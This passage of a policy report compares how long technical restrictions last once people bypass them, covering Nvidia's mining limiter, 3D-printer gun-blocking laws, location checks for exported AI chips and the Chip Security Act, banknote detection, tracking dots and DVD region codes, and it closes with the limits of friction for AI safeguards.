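Ethereum's price affected what people paid for cards. Wilson studied daily prices from June to September 2021 and found that a 1 percent rise in Ethereum went with a 0.22 percent rise in the price of an unrestricted RTX 3080. He found a similar link for the RTX 3060 Ti but no significant link for the RTX 3070 or 3090, which gave miners less speed for their money.

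The limiter did not end the shortage. In December 2021, seven months after Nvidia extended it to the more powerful cards, most of the company's newest cards still cost more than twice their list price on eBay. TechSpot (2021) named mining as the main reason. By then, miners could partly bypass the limiter, or they could use AMD cards or the RTX 3090, which were unrestricted. They could also mine some currencies that the limiter did not slow, though these were usually less profitable.

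Graphics card prices fell in 2022. In May, the month of the full unlock, Nvidia's cards averaged 14 percent above list price and AMD's 6 percent, and shops had plenty of both, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Pricing Update For May 2022* (2022). A month later, Nvidia's cards were 2 percent above list price and AMD's were 8 percent below, as HotHardware's *Radeon Graphics Card Prices Plunge Below MSRP Amid Crypto Crash* reports. If the limiter had been the main thing keeping miners away, removing it should have raised Nvidia's prices.

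Miners stayed away because mining no longer paid. According to WePC, it was less than a tenth as profitable in June 2022 as in mid-May 2021. Falling cryptocurrency prices and rising electricity costs hurt miners' earnings far more than Nvidia's limiter, which could cut a miner's income by half at most.

The limiter probably helped some gamers buy cards for less in the summer of 2021, and still helped a little after the 70 percent unlock. It slowed new cards when mining was most profitable, and the full unlock came too late to be worth much. By then most miners were already running at 70 to 75 percent of full speed, so the full unlock raised their income by about a third rather than doubling it.

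### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. It now chooses who adds the next transactions from among people who have deposited some of their own coins, instead of holding a guessing contest. Until then, roughly 20 million GPUs had been mining the currency, according to Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022).

Some miners switched to other currencies. Kiffer and colleagues found that those currencies absorbed at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power at first, and that more than five months later they still held at least 12 percent. The same work earned only about an eighth of what it had on Ethereum. Two large companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, turned their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing.

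About a month after the change, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer tested it by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical test, on an RTX 3080 Ti. The speed rose from 75 million hashes a second with an older driver to more than 103 million with the new one. Even at the higher speed, mining lost money after electricity costs, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

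Nvidia did not announce the change, and KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* pointed out that the driver's release notes did not mention it. Some people suspected that the company wanted to sell its remaining stock to miners. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, since so few miners were still buying. Nvidia had kept the limiter in its drivers for five months after NiceHash defeated it on most cards, and removed it only after the mining it was meant to slow had ended.

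## Restrictions required by law: 3D printers and AI chips

In 2026, New York and California passed laws that may eventually force 3D printers sold there to refuse to make gun parts. Congress was also considering a bill that would make exporters of AI chips verify where the chips end up. There is little earlier experience to judge such mandates by, because the European plan to make banknote detection compulsory never became law.

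A law with performance standards could address one weakness of the older restrictions by holding every maker to the same minimum. Makers of DVD players had to include a region check, but some cheap brands made it weak because customers didn't want it, and AMD never limited mining. Such a law would not stop owners from studying the machine at home or make a difficult detection problem easier.

### The two printer laws

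A 3D printer makes an object from a digital design, usually by building up thin layers of melted plastic. Most people print things like toys, brackets and repair parts, but a few print parts for "ghost guns", homemade firearms without serial numbers.

New York's law was part of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the definitions and deadlines, and its *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the sales ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 26 September, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) includes the final text.

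| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the printer must refuse | Firearms, their major components, unfinished frames, and parts that turn a gun into a machine gun | Firearms and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun |
| Who sets the standard | The state's criminal justice agency, after advice from an expert group | The state's Department of Justice, after ASTM International publishes an industry standard |
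| When the sales ban starts | One year after the state issues its rules | One year after the department issues its rules or guidance |
| What could postpone it | The expert group finds that the technology is not feasible | ASTM publishes no standard, or its standard does not show that the technology is feasible |
| Exemptions | Approved sales to gunsmiths with both a state and a federal licence | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

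Both laws state the requirement for printers in nearly the same words. A printer may not start any job until an algorithm has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or a listed part. If the check depends on an online service that is down, the printer must stay idle. New York's definition of a 3D printer also includes computer-controlled machines that cut objects out of solid material.

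In New York, state agencies have 90 days from the date the section takes effect to convene the expert group. The group then has a year to recommend standards, and the state has nine months to turn them into rules. The sales ban would begin in late May 2029 if every step took the full time allowed, counting from the day of signing. The group can stop this process by reporting that blocking is not yet feasible. The state then has no duty to issue rules until the group finds that blocking is feasible, and the law sets no deadline for that finding.

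California's ban depends on a suitable standard from ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published one. If it has, the department has up to two years to write its own requirements. A standard already in place in July 2027 could lead to a ban by July 2030, and one published just before July 2029 could lead to a ban as late as 2032. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look for one, and the ban may never start.

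Earlier drafts of the Californian bill were much stricter. One would have banned sales of unapproved printers from 1 December 2029 whether or not ASTM had acted, and would have made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns. EFF found the proposal more troubling than those in New York and Washington State, and argued that this crime would in effect outlaw open-source printer software, although it applied only to owners with that intent. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that late amendments replaced the fixed deadlines with a wait for ASTM to act, but also extended the bill to industrial machines. The final text does not make it a crime to bypass the block.

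Both laws regulate sales, so people can keep the printers they have. Udinmwen (2026), in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*, reported that California will exempt existing machines. That seems right for a machine that stays with its owner, but neither state's ban on selling printers without firearm-blocking technology makes an exception for used ones, so people in either state may find it hard to resell an old printer legally.

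### Recognising a gun part

Banknotes are easier to detect than gun parts because central banks design them and can add rings or a hidden pattern that a machine can find. A counterfeiter also has to copy the design closely for the note to pass. Gun designs carry no such marks, and a gun part can vary in shape as long as it works. EFF says currency has a "very specific and static design", whereas a ban on shapes that perform a certain function is a moving target.

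The proposed detectors would compare each file with a library of known gun parts and reject anything similar enough. In *‘It’s not going to work’*, an Associated Press report, Lieb (2026) quotes the engineering professor Solomon Diamond, who likened the idea to an app that identifies a tree from a photograph. An employee of Physna, a company that sells software for searching by shape, told Lieb that the technique was mature and ready for this job. The employee has a commercial interest in that claim. Engineers do already search for parts by shape, but it is less clear that software can tell from a part's shape what the part is for.

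Rory Mir of EFF gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook, which might resemble a small part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Some harmless pipes may also look like gun parts. California exempts printers that make only props, presumably because a film prop can look almost exactly like a real gun, but a school theatre that uses one printer for everything would not qualify.

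The detector's setting matters more to some owners than to others. Suppose it wrongly stops one harmless print in 1,000. A hobbyist who prints 100 objects a year would be wrongly blocked about once in ten years, while a workshop that prints 500 different parts a day would be blocked about every other day. A detector that rejects a hook once will probably reject it every time, so a company whose main product is that hook could not make it at all.

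Printers also have no representation of the finished object. As EFF explains, a program called a slicer divides a 3D model into flat layers and converts them into a long list of movements for the printer to carry out. In EFF's example, the list for a simple rectangular block with a few holes was 173,490 lines long. Many printers have too little computing power to rebuild the shape from such a list and compare it with a library.

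EFF therefore expects manufacturers to choose between two approaches. In the first, the printer sends each file to a remote server for checking, which exposes private and commercial designs to whoever runs the server. In the second, the slicer checks the file and digitally signs the instructions, and the printer accepts only signed instructions. This keeps the design on the owner's computer but limits the printer to slicers the manufacturer has approved.

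New York's law also allows the state to build a library of gun files, including scans of guns police have seized, and to share it with manufacturers and software developers. The library would help the detector recognize new designs. It would also be a large collection of working gun blueprints, so the law requires safeguards against theft and misuse.

### The case for blocking

Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, welcomed New York's law as the first to set safety standards for 3D printers. The law's supporters worry mainly about people who cannot legally buy a gun, such as children and convicted felons, but can buy a printer for a few hundred dollars. Seventeen states already prohibit 3D-printed guns or require serial numbers on them. Those laws work only if the maker obeys them or the police find out, whereas a block built into the printer would act before the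 gun is made.

Police are finding more homemade guns. Lieb cites a Justice Department report on crime guns that police passed on to federal authorities, which included about 1,600 homemade guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The report did not separate printed guns from guns assembled from kits, so it doesn't show how many a printer block could have prevented. According to EFF, ghost guns often come from mass-produced kits sold online, which would be a ready substitute for a printed part.

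The main argument for blocking is that it could deter most would-be gun makers even if some can get around it. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, writes that supporters hope most people will give up if their printer blocks the job. She also expects manufacturers to add the block everywhere if two such large states require it, which would make printers without it harder to find.

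How much it would help to make guns harder to print depends on who prints them. EFF points out that making a working firearm with a consumer printer is slow and error-prone, and still takes some technical knowledge. People who manage it are unlikely to be deterred by one more obstacle. Everytown mentions an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The case is good evidence that printed guns can be a serious problem, but someone who has made that many would probably have looked for a way around a block. An added obstacle will matter more if better printers attract people with less skill and patience, and EFF accepts that the machines are improving.

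Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group backed both states' proposals but that "it's not going to work". He called the legislation mainly a political statement, because criminals would change their designs or print elsewhere.

### Open designs and the manufacturer's control

Schneier accepts the goal of the New York law but thinks the method will fail, because it tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing particular things. EFF adds that the people who design printed guns are skilled, and once they publish a file that the detectors miss, anyone able to print a gun today can use it. Friction would then protect the public only between the file's appearance and the next library update. A printer that never connects to the internet might not get the update.

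EFF's second objection would hold even if the detector worked well. Many people run their printers with open-source software. If a printer accepts only signed instructions, the slicer needs a secret key to sign them, and a program whose code is public cannot keep that key secret. GIMP faced much the same difficulty with the banknote detector, but it could omit the detector, whereas a printer that required signatures would reject files from an unapproved slicer.

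Manufacturers have already tried to restrict other companies' software for their own reasons. According to EFF, the printer maker Bambu Lab issued updates that made it harder to use OrcaSlicer, an open-source slicer, and made some concessions after customers protested. With a legal duty to control the software, a company would have a better excuse to refuse such concessions. It could then charge for features that used to be free or make its printers accept only its own materials. If it went out of business, its customers' printers might stop working.

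A mandate would also cost small manufacturers more per printer, because each company would have to write or license a detector and keep it up to date. The cost would be lower if a public body supplied the detector free, as the central banks do for banknotes. New York plans to share its library of files, but its law does not commit the state to providing a finished program.

EFF also fears that the list of forbidden shapes will grow. Companies might want to block toys based on their characters or spare parts for their machines, and governments might want to block protest symbols. Farrar reports no plans for this. Both states define the detector's task in terms of firearms, so they would need new laws to require more. But the definitions don't prevent manufacturers from choosing to block more, and police found other uses for tracking dots once printers were adding them.

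Adobe was free to turn down an unreliable detector, but printer makers will not be once a ban begins. New York's expert group and, in California, ASTM and the Department of Justice will instead decide what errors are tolerable. The New York law does not specify how many false positives would make a detector infeasible. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, urged other states not to follow New York before its rules had taken effect. California followed New York ten weeks later, but it will not have to invent a standard itself because it is waiting for ASTM.

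### Location checks and licences for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have continued to bring some in. Manufacturers can't tell from a chip itself where it is after the sale. Several proposals would require chips to help prove their location, or to stop working unless they receive permission to continue.

A location check relies on the speed of light. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* describes a check in which a chip would exchange messages with a distant server over a secure channel, and the server would measure the delay. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the delay covers a round trip, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds can be no more than 150 × *t* kilometres from the server.

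If a chip legally exported to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in that city within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres, and it could be next door on a slow connection. Because delays can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer, the check can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right place but cannot prove that a slow one has moved. The former engineer Tim Fist told reporters that the method would identify which country a chip is in.

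The server also has to identify which chip is replying. Each chip would sign its reply with its own secret key, so the scheme is only as secure as those keys. Brass and Aarne (2024) analyzed this approach in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Fist had earlier co-written *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It argued that governments could use security features in the hardware to enforce rules on advanced chips. Many chips already have the basic features. An iPhone uses them to keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that its data-centre computers have not been tampered with. With reliable controls, the report argued, the government could aim its export rules at particular uses and buyers instead of banning whole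 classes of chip. It acknowledged that existing features would need to be much tougher to resist a well-funded opponent with physical access to the chip.

Later technical papers described restrictions that went beyond location. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a system in which a chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. He thought a firmware update could add this to some existing chips within a year. Kulp and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a study for the research organisation RAND, also considered chips that could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The owner could run ordinary jobs on these chips but could not link thousands of them to train a very large model.

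Petrie conceded that someone with physical access could defeat a firmware licence, but he expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Owners of Nvidia cards needed only a downloaded program to defeat the mining limiter. A chip licence would have the same weakness if its firmware contained a flaw that software alone could exploit.

A location check traces a smuggled chip but does not stop it from working. Smugglers could disconnect the chip from the server, but inspectors would notice the missing replies. If 200 of a customer's 1,000 chips stopped responding, an inspector would know which data centre to visit. Investigators could then act against the company that bought the chips, even if they could not recover them.

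### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

Nvidia objected to controls of this kind in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Reber argued that building either into a chip would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit against all users, including hospitals and banks. He rejected the comparison with services that locate or erase a lost phone, because those are optional and controlled by the owner.

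The company also had a commercial reason to speak up. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. Foreign customers who suspect that the US government can track or disable their chips may buy from someone else.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while keeping them open to wiretaps. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of it. With legal authority, investigators could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Critics objected that the stored keys would be a target for thieves and that the government might misuse them.

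In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could make the chip accept false identifying information. The calls would still be encrypted, but investigators could no longer use the stored key to listen. The project had failed by 1996. Few people wanted a telephone that the government could tap, and customers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

Clipper supports Reber's general point that a secret government design may contain flaws its makers missed. But the flaw Blaze found let owners escape the wiretap and did not give outsiders access to their calls, so it is more like the mining limiter bypasses than the break-ins Reber warned of. Clipper was also voluntary, so buyers could reject it. Under a mandate, every exported American chip would have the control, although customers could still buy Chinese chips.

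The comparison fits some proposals better than others. A server that measures delays doesn't need a key to the customer's data, so stealing its records would reveal where chips are but not what they compute. A licence that can switch a chip off is more dangerous, because someone who took over the licensing system could stop many data centres at once.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, first planned a bill in 2025 that would have regulators both track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other members of both parties introduced in the House on 15 May 2025, focused on location. It would require makers such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip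 smuggling* (2025).

The draft excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The draft also did not require kill switches, and it left stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study. These choices addressed part of Nvidia's objection three months before Reber published it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether the technology was ready, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answered a similar letter from trade associations by pointing to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It argued that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would take little technical change. The associations wanted proof that the system worked on a global scale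 before anyone deployed it, which the fund called a Catch-22.

Nvidia itself seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The action fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software for checking location is "technically feasible to develop". Neither remark shows that the check would stop a determined smuggler.

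The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports, using techniques that were already feasible when the act became law. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that a year is too long. She also objects to the bill's reference to "periodic" inspections, because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can arrange for the right number of chips to be there.

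By autumn, the Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was to be added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was still not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December 2026.

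Even if Congress passes the act, chips may not need any new features. The Commerce Department would choose among options that include location signals, inspections of data centres and written assurances from companies. If it chose inspections or written assurances, exporters could comply with the chips they sell now.

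## Why some restrictions lasted and others did not

The printer bans and the proposed Chip Security Act have no track record yet, so the evidence about what makes a restriction last comes from the four older cases. The table covers region codes only for DVDs, because Blu-ray and games consoles had different rules.

| | Banknote detection (CDS) | Tracking dots | Region codes on DVDs | Nvidia's mining limiter |
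|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2003 at the latest | Mid-1980s; most of the industry from 1993 | 1997 | February 2021 |
| First public bypass | 2004 at the latest | 2018 at the latest | 1997 | March 2021 |
| First bypass that needs no skill | Probably 2004 | 2018, for some patterns | 1997 | March 2021 on one model; May 2022 on most |
| Withdrawal | None | None known | None | October 2022 |
| End of effect | Unknown | Unknown | Gradual, with no clear date | Partial from August 2021, complete by September 2022 |
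| Sponsor | Central banks | Central banks and governments, through printer makers | Film studios | Nvidia |
| Motive for bypass | Counterfeiting; lawful pictures of money | Anonymity | Films that are cheaper, earlier or not on sale at home | Mining income |
| Substitutes | Editors without the check | Ink-jet printers | Foreign players, Video CDs, illegal copies | AMD cards, unrestricted Nvidia cards |
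| Status in December 2026 | In use | In use, tolerated | On some discs, tolerated | Withdrawn |

The date of the first bypass is a poor guide to how long a restriction stays in products. People could get around three of the four restrictions within little more than a year. Of those three, only the mining limiter is gone, and Nvidia kept it for nineteen months after the first bypass. We therefore need to explain both why bypasses usually come quickly and why makers so often keep the restriction anyway.

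### Why one bypass can serve everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, published in 2002 by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, gives the best-known explanation of why copy protection fails. The paper calls all the ways people share copied files the "darknet", from internet networks to discs passed between friends. It assumes that some users will always manage to get a popular film, song or program in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link these people to one another. If all three assumptions hold, copy protection has to stop every user, because one person who gets past it can supply the rest.

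That is a very high standard. Suppose a million people own a protected film, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being able to unlock it. The chance that none of them can is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

*DarkNet* (2002), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, summed up a Microsoft paper's argument about copy protection as "break once, infringe anywhere". According to the post, independent security experts had agreed on this for years. The paper got so much attention partly because it came from employees of Microsoft, which had previously supported copy protection.

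Biddle and colleagues also called a system weak if a trick that works on one copy works on all the others. Their example was DVD encryption. People spread DeCSS, a program that breaks this encryption, on websites and even on T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such a tool.

Nvidia's limiter was weak in the same way, since a single program unlocked most of the affected cards. DVD players varied more, but the variety hardly mattered to customers who could buy a converted one. Printer makers use many different dot patterns, and no known program removes them all.

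The darknet argument also applies better to files than to tools. Once someone unlocks a film, everyone else can watch it, whereas a printer owner has to deal with tracking dots on every page. Biddle and colleagues also foresaw that people can't easily check whether they have removed a mark that identifies them, and this doubt protects the dots.

Their paper makes a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. They wrote that even a weak protection system is highly effective when people can share only within small, isolated groups, but that even a sophisticated one is useless when everyone can share instantly with everyone else. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and the law can affect how easily people share. Napster, the first big file-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs. Courts ordered it to block copyrighted ones, and it lost users as the index shrank. On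 the networks that followed, a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, which made those users good targets for lawsuits.

### Doctorow's argument about general-purpose computers

The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow thought the fight over copying was only the beginning. In his conference talk *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), he said a legislature could ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car, but could not demand a wheel that works for everybody except bank robbers, because nobody knows how to make one.

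Doctorow argued that engineers can build a computer that runs any program, but not one that runs every program except those that someone dislikes. At best, he said, they can add software to an ordinary computer that monitors its owner and overrides the owner's decisions. He expected each failed control to lead to a stricter one, and the next demands to come from industries with far more influence than Hollywood. One of his examples was 3D printing, since design files for making a semi-automatic rifle fully automatic had appeared that year. Schneier cited Doctorow's talk when he objected to New York's printer bill.

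The mining limiter fits this argument well. A graphics card can do almost any calculation, and Nvidia tried to slow one kind without slowing the others. Owners kept looking for ways around the limit until they found them. The printer laws may also lead to the kind of control Doctorow described, if printers end up accepting only signed instructions.

Banknote detection is harder to reconcile with Doctorow's argument. He is right that the restriction never reached the computer, since someone with Photoshop can still process a picture of a banknote on the same machine by opening it in GIMP. But the restriction applies to Photoshop, which remains useful to nearly all of Adobe's customers even if it can't process banknotes, just as a car remains useful without a hands-free phone. The central banks also did not respond to bypasses by taking control of people's machines. Officials shelved the European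 plan that might have led to this, and the check is still only in products whose makers agreed to include it.

### Six possible reasons for survival

The four restrictions suggest that moving a check deeper into the hardware is not enough to make it last. Nvidia's mining limiter relied on the chip and its firmware as well as the driver, and outsiders partly defeated it within six months. The banknote check is ordinary software in an image editor, and Adobe has kept it for more than twenty years. All four restrictions ran at least partly on equipment that the owner had at home, so we can't tell from them how much running the check on a server would have helped.

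The ability to update a restriction doesn't explain which ones lasted either. Nvidia revised its limiter twice, yet that limiter is the only one of the four restrictions that has gone. Makers of DVD players could do little to change machines they had already sold, but discs still carry region codes. Nvidia's updates failed partly because the revised versions came with new cards, while people with older cards could keep the driver that suited them. Biddle and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem with detectors built into hardware. They expected the detectors to become ineffective within days, while customers would want to use the machines for years.

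A narrow target makes a restriction easier to tolerate, but not much harder to bypass. Ethereum mining was about as easy to recognise as any use could be, and miners still bypassed the limiter. Tracking dots target no particular use, and they have lasted longest. Early software failed to recognise even some banknotes. The E-Sylum's *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004), an item in a collectors' newsletter, quotes a writer for the trade paper *Network World* who tested Photoshop CS that January. The program recognised the new $20 bill and several euro, Canadian and British notes, but missed the $1, $10, $50 and $100 bills and the old $20.

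The burden on lawful users explains more about which restrictions lasted. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a device with a built-in detector is strictly less useful than a rival's device without one, so they thought manufacturers were unlikely to adopt detectors widely unless the law required it. Much the same happened with region codes. Manufacturers accepted the check only because they needed the decryption keys, and many made it easy to switch off.

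Adobe, however, adopted banknote detection without any law requiring it, and its customers did not leave for GIMP. The change made Photoshop less useful only to people who wanted to edit images of banknotes. But a restriction that barely affects most users may still not last, as the mining limiter had almost no effect on gamers and lasted twenty months.

An easy bypass tends to appear sooner when people can make money from it. Fully removing a mining limiter could double a miner's income, and several companies competed to supply a way to do it. Sellers could charge extra for region-free players. Most people earn nothing by removing printer tracking dots, and the first easy tool for doing so appeared decades after the dots were introduced.

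Two facts don't fit this explanation well. The first bypass of the mining limiter was Nvidia's own mistake and had nothing to do with miners' income. And although counterfeiting can pay well, no company like NiceHash seems to advertise tools for defeating the banknote check. Perhaps a legal market matters as much as the size of the reward, since a company can advertise to miners and film fans but hardly to counterfeiters. Counterfeiters can also use an editor that lacks the check.

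The best predictor of whether a maker keeps a restriction after a bypass is whether a sponsor still wants it and can influence the maker. The Federal Reserve set aside $2.9 million for counterfeiting deterrence research in fiscal 2003, Route Fifty reported, and the central banks still pay Digimarc to maintain the banknote detection software. Their group, the CBCDG, had 27 banks in 2004, by Murdoch's count, and now has 36 members, including note printing authorities.

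Nvidia backed its mining limiter itself, and it lost its reason to continue when Ethereum mining ended. Region locking of PlayStation games declined in a similar way once Sony left the choice to publishers. In 2008, EFF wrote that online music was giving up copy protection while other industries kept it. The darknet argument applied to all these industries, so it can't by itself explain why music companies gave up copy protection first.

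A restriction can last without its sponsor paying for it, as tracking dots show. Printer manufacturers seem to bear the small cost themselves, and there is no public contract for the dots like Digimarc's.

### How much friction prevents

A restriction can stay in products for decades without preventing much harm. Its defenders usually reply that it only has to make misuse more difficult. In *Code v2*, a book about how software regulates behaviour, Lessig (2006) wrote, "Locks can be picked, but that does not mean locks are useless." One of his examples was American export controls on encryption, which held back commercial software but never stopped the code from spreading. Enthusiasts could get strong encryption from many websites, but companies such as IBM and Netscape would not sell products that broke the rules.

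Technology Liberation Front's *peer to peer and exponential math* (2006) quotes a critic who complained that the darknet argument "simply proves too much". He compared copy protection with drug laws. People can argue that drug laws do more harm than good, but some people evading them doesn't prove it. In his view, the purpose of the law is to shrink the black market.

In his earlier *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow answered the claim that copy protection works like a speed bump. He said he only needed to search for a copy that someone smarter had unlocked, so he didn't need the skill to break the lock himself.

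Part of the disagreement comes from the metaphor of a "speed bump". Princeton CITP's *What is a Speedbump?* separates two meanings. Some people want a delay, such as three months in which a film can sell at a premium price. When the post was written, most copy protection failed within hours or days, although Denuvo has since lasted long enough to protect some games. Other people want to make the illegal route less convenient than the legal one. According to the post, this is feasible if the legal route is attractive. Nvidia's dedicated mining processors were not an attractive alternative, and film studios often had nothing to offer European viewers until the local release.

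Measurements of friction are rare. Some of the best come from research on internet censorship in China, which has a very different purpose from the restrictions in this report but also depends on how many people bother to get around it. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes the block as a kind of tax. People can get past it with a VPN, but relatively few find the access worth the time and money.

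In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested the effect of removing most of the effort of getting around censorship. They gave two-thirds of roughly 1,400 university students in Beijing a free bypass tool for 18 months. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that fewer than 5 percent of the students without further incentives used it to read foreign news. Most of these students did not want the news enough to look for it even with free access, so friction was not the main thing holding them back.

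But demand can change. Other students received newsletters and took quizzes with small cash prizes during the first four months. Their reading of the *New York Times* Chinese website rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading it after the prizes stopped.

A new block can create demand for a bypass. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that when a government suddenly blocks something people are used to, those people have a reason to learn how to get around censorship, and can then also reach material blocked long ago. VPN downloads in China rose after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014, according to Stanford APARC, and many of the new users moved on from pictures of pop stars to political sites. Nvidia avoided provoking its existing customers this way by limiting only new cards, and the printer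 laws also do not affect machines people already own.

How much harm friction prevents depends on who causes the harm. In the invented example below, casual users make nearly all the attempts at misuse, but a few determined users cause nearly all the damage. The calculation assumes that within each group, harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so stopping 90 percent of casual attempts prevents 90 percent of the harm from casual users.

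| | Share of attempts | Share of harm | Success rate | Attempts stopped, as a share of all attempts | Harm prevented, as a share of all harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Casual users | 95% | 5% | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Determined users | 5% | 95% | 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | – | 86% | 14% |

A maker who counted blocked attempts would conclude that the restriction was working very well, even though 86 percent of the harm would still happen. If someone then published a program that let casual users also succeed 90 percent of the time, the share of attempts blocked would fall from 86 percent to 10 percent, but the share of harm prevented would fall only from 14 percent to 10 percent.

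The restriction prevents more harm if casual users cause more of it. If their share of the harm is *s* and the original success rates apply, the restriction prevents 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) of the total, which is half when casual users cause half of the harm. American counterfeiting in 2005 may have been close to that case, because opportunists and petty criminals accounted for 56 percent of the value passed. Counting both groups as casual users gives about 55 percent of the harm prevented. The true figure was probably lower, since petty criminals are more persistent than the casual users in the example.

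These shares can also change. The National Research Council warned in 2007 that digital imaging was giving opportunists and petty criminals abilities that only professionals used to have. If casual users can do more damage, friction can prevent more harm. But the methods that counterfeiters exchange online also help casual users get around it.

### The limits of four cases

Four cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, especially when several of the features occur together. Banknote detection has a narrow target and a committed sponsor, and it causes most users little inconvenience. No one can remove one of these features to see whether the restriction would still have lasted. It is also easy to find reasons for an outcome that is already known.

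Banknote detection and tracking dots are not really independent successes either. Currency News reports that the central banks' deterrence group grew out of a G10 study group from the early 1990s, apparently the same one that dealt with the Japanese printer makers. Both restrictions may have lasted because central banks are unusually patient and have influence over many companies.

This comparison includes only restrictions that became publicly known. Hardly anyone knew about printer tracking dots before 2004, and other restrictions may still be secret. Some may have failed so early that nobody wrote about them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the four known cases lasted a longer or shorter time than is typical.

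AI safeguards differ from the other restrictions most in how much harm a single failure can do. A counterfeit $20 note costs a shop $20, and a studio loses a few sales to a region-free player. Central banks and studios can tolerate many such losses, so a restriction that some people get around can be good enough for decades. If someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, a single success might do more harm than all other misuse combined.

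Suppose ten determined people try to do something a safeguard is meant to prevent, and the safeguard cuts each person's chance of success from 90 percent to 20 percent. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The same reduction in each counterfeiter's chance of success would be a major success for a central bank.

### Five predictions about AI models

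The record still supports some expectations that evidence on AI models could contradict. A few of the thresholds come from the older cases, and the rest are judgements.

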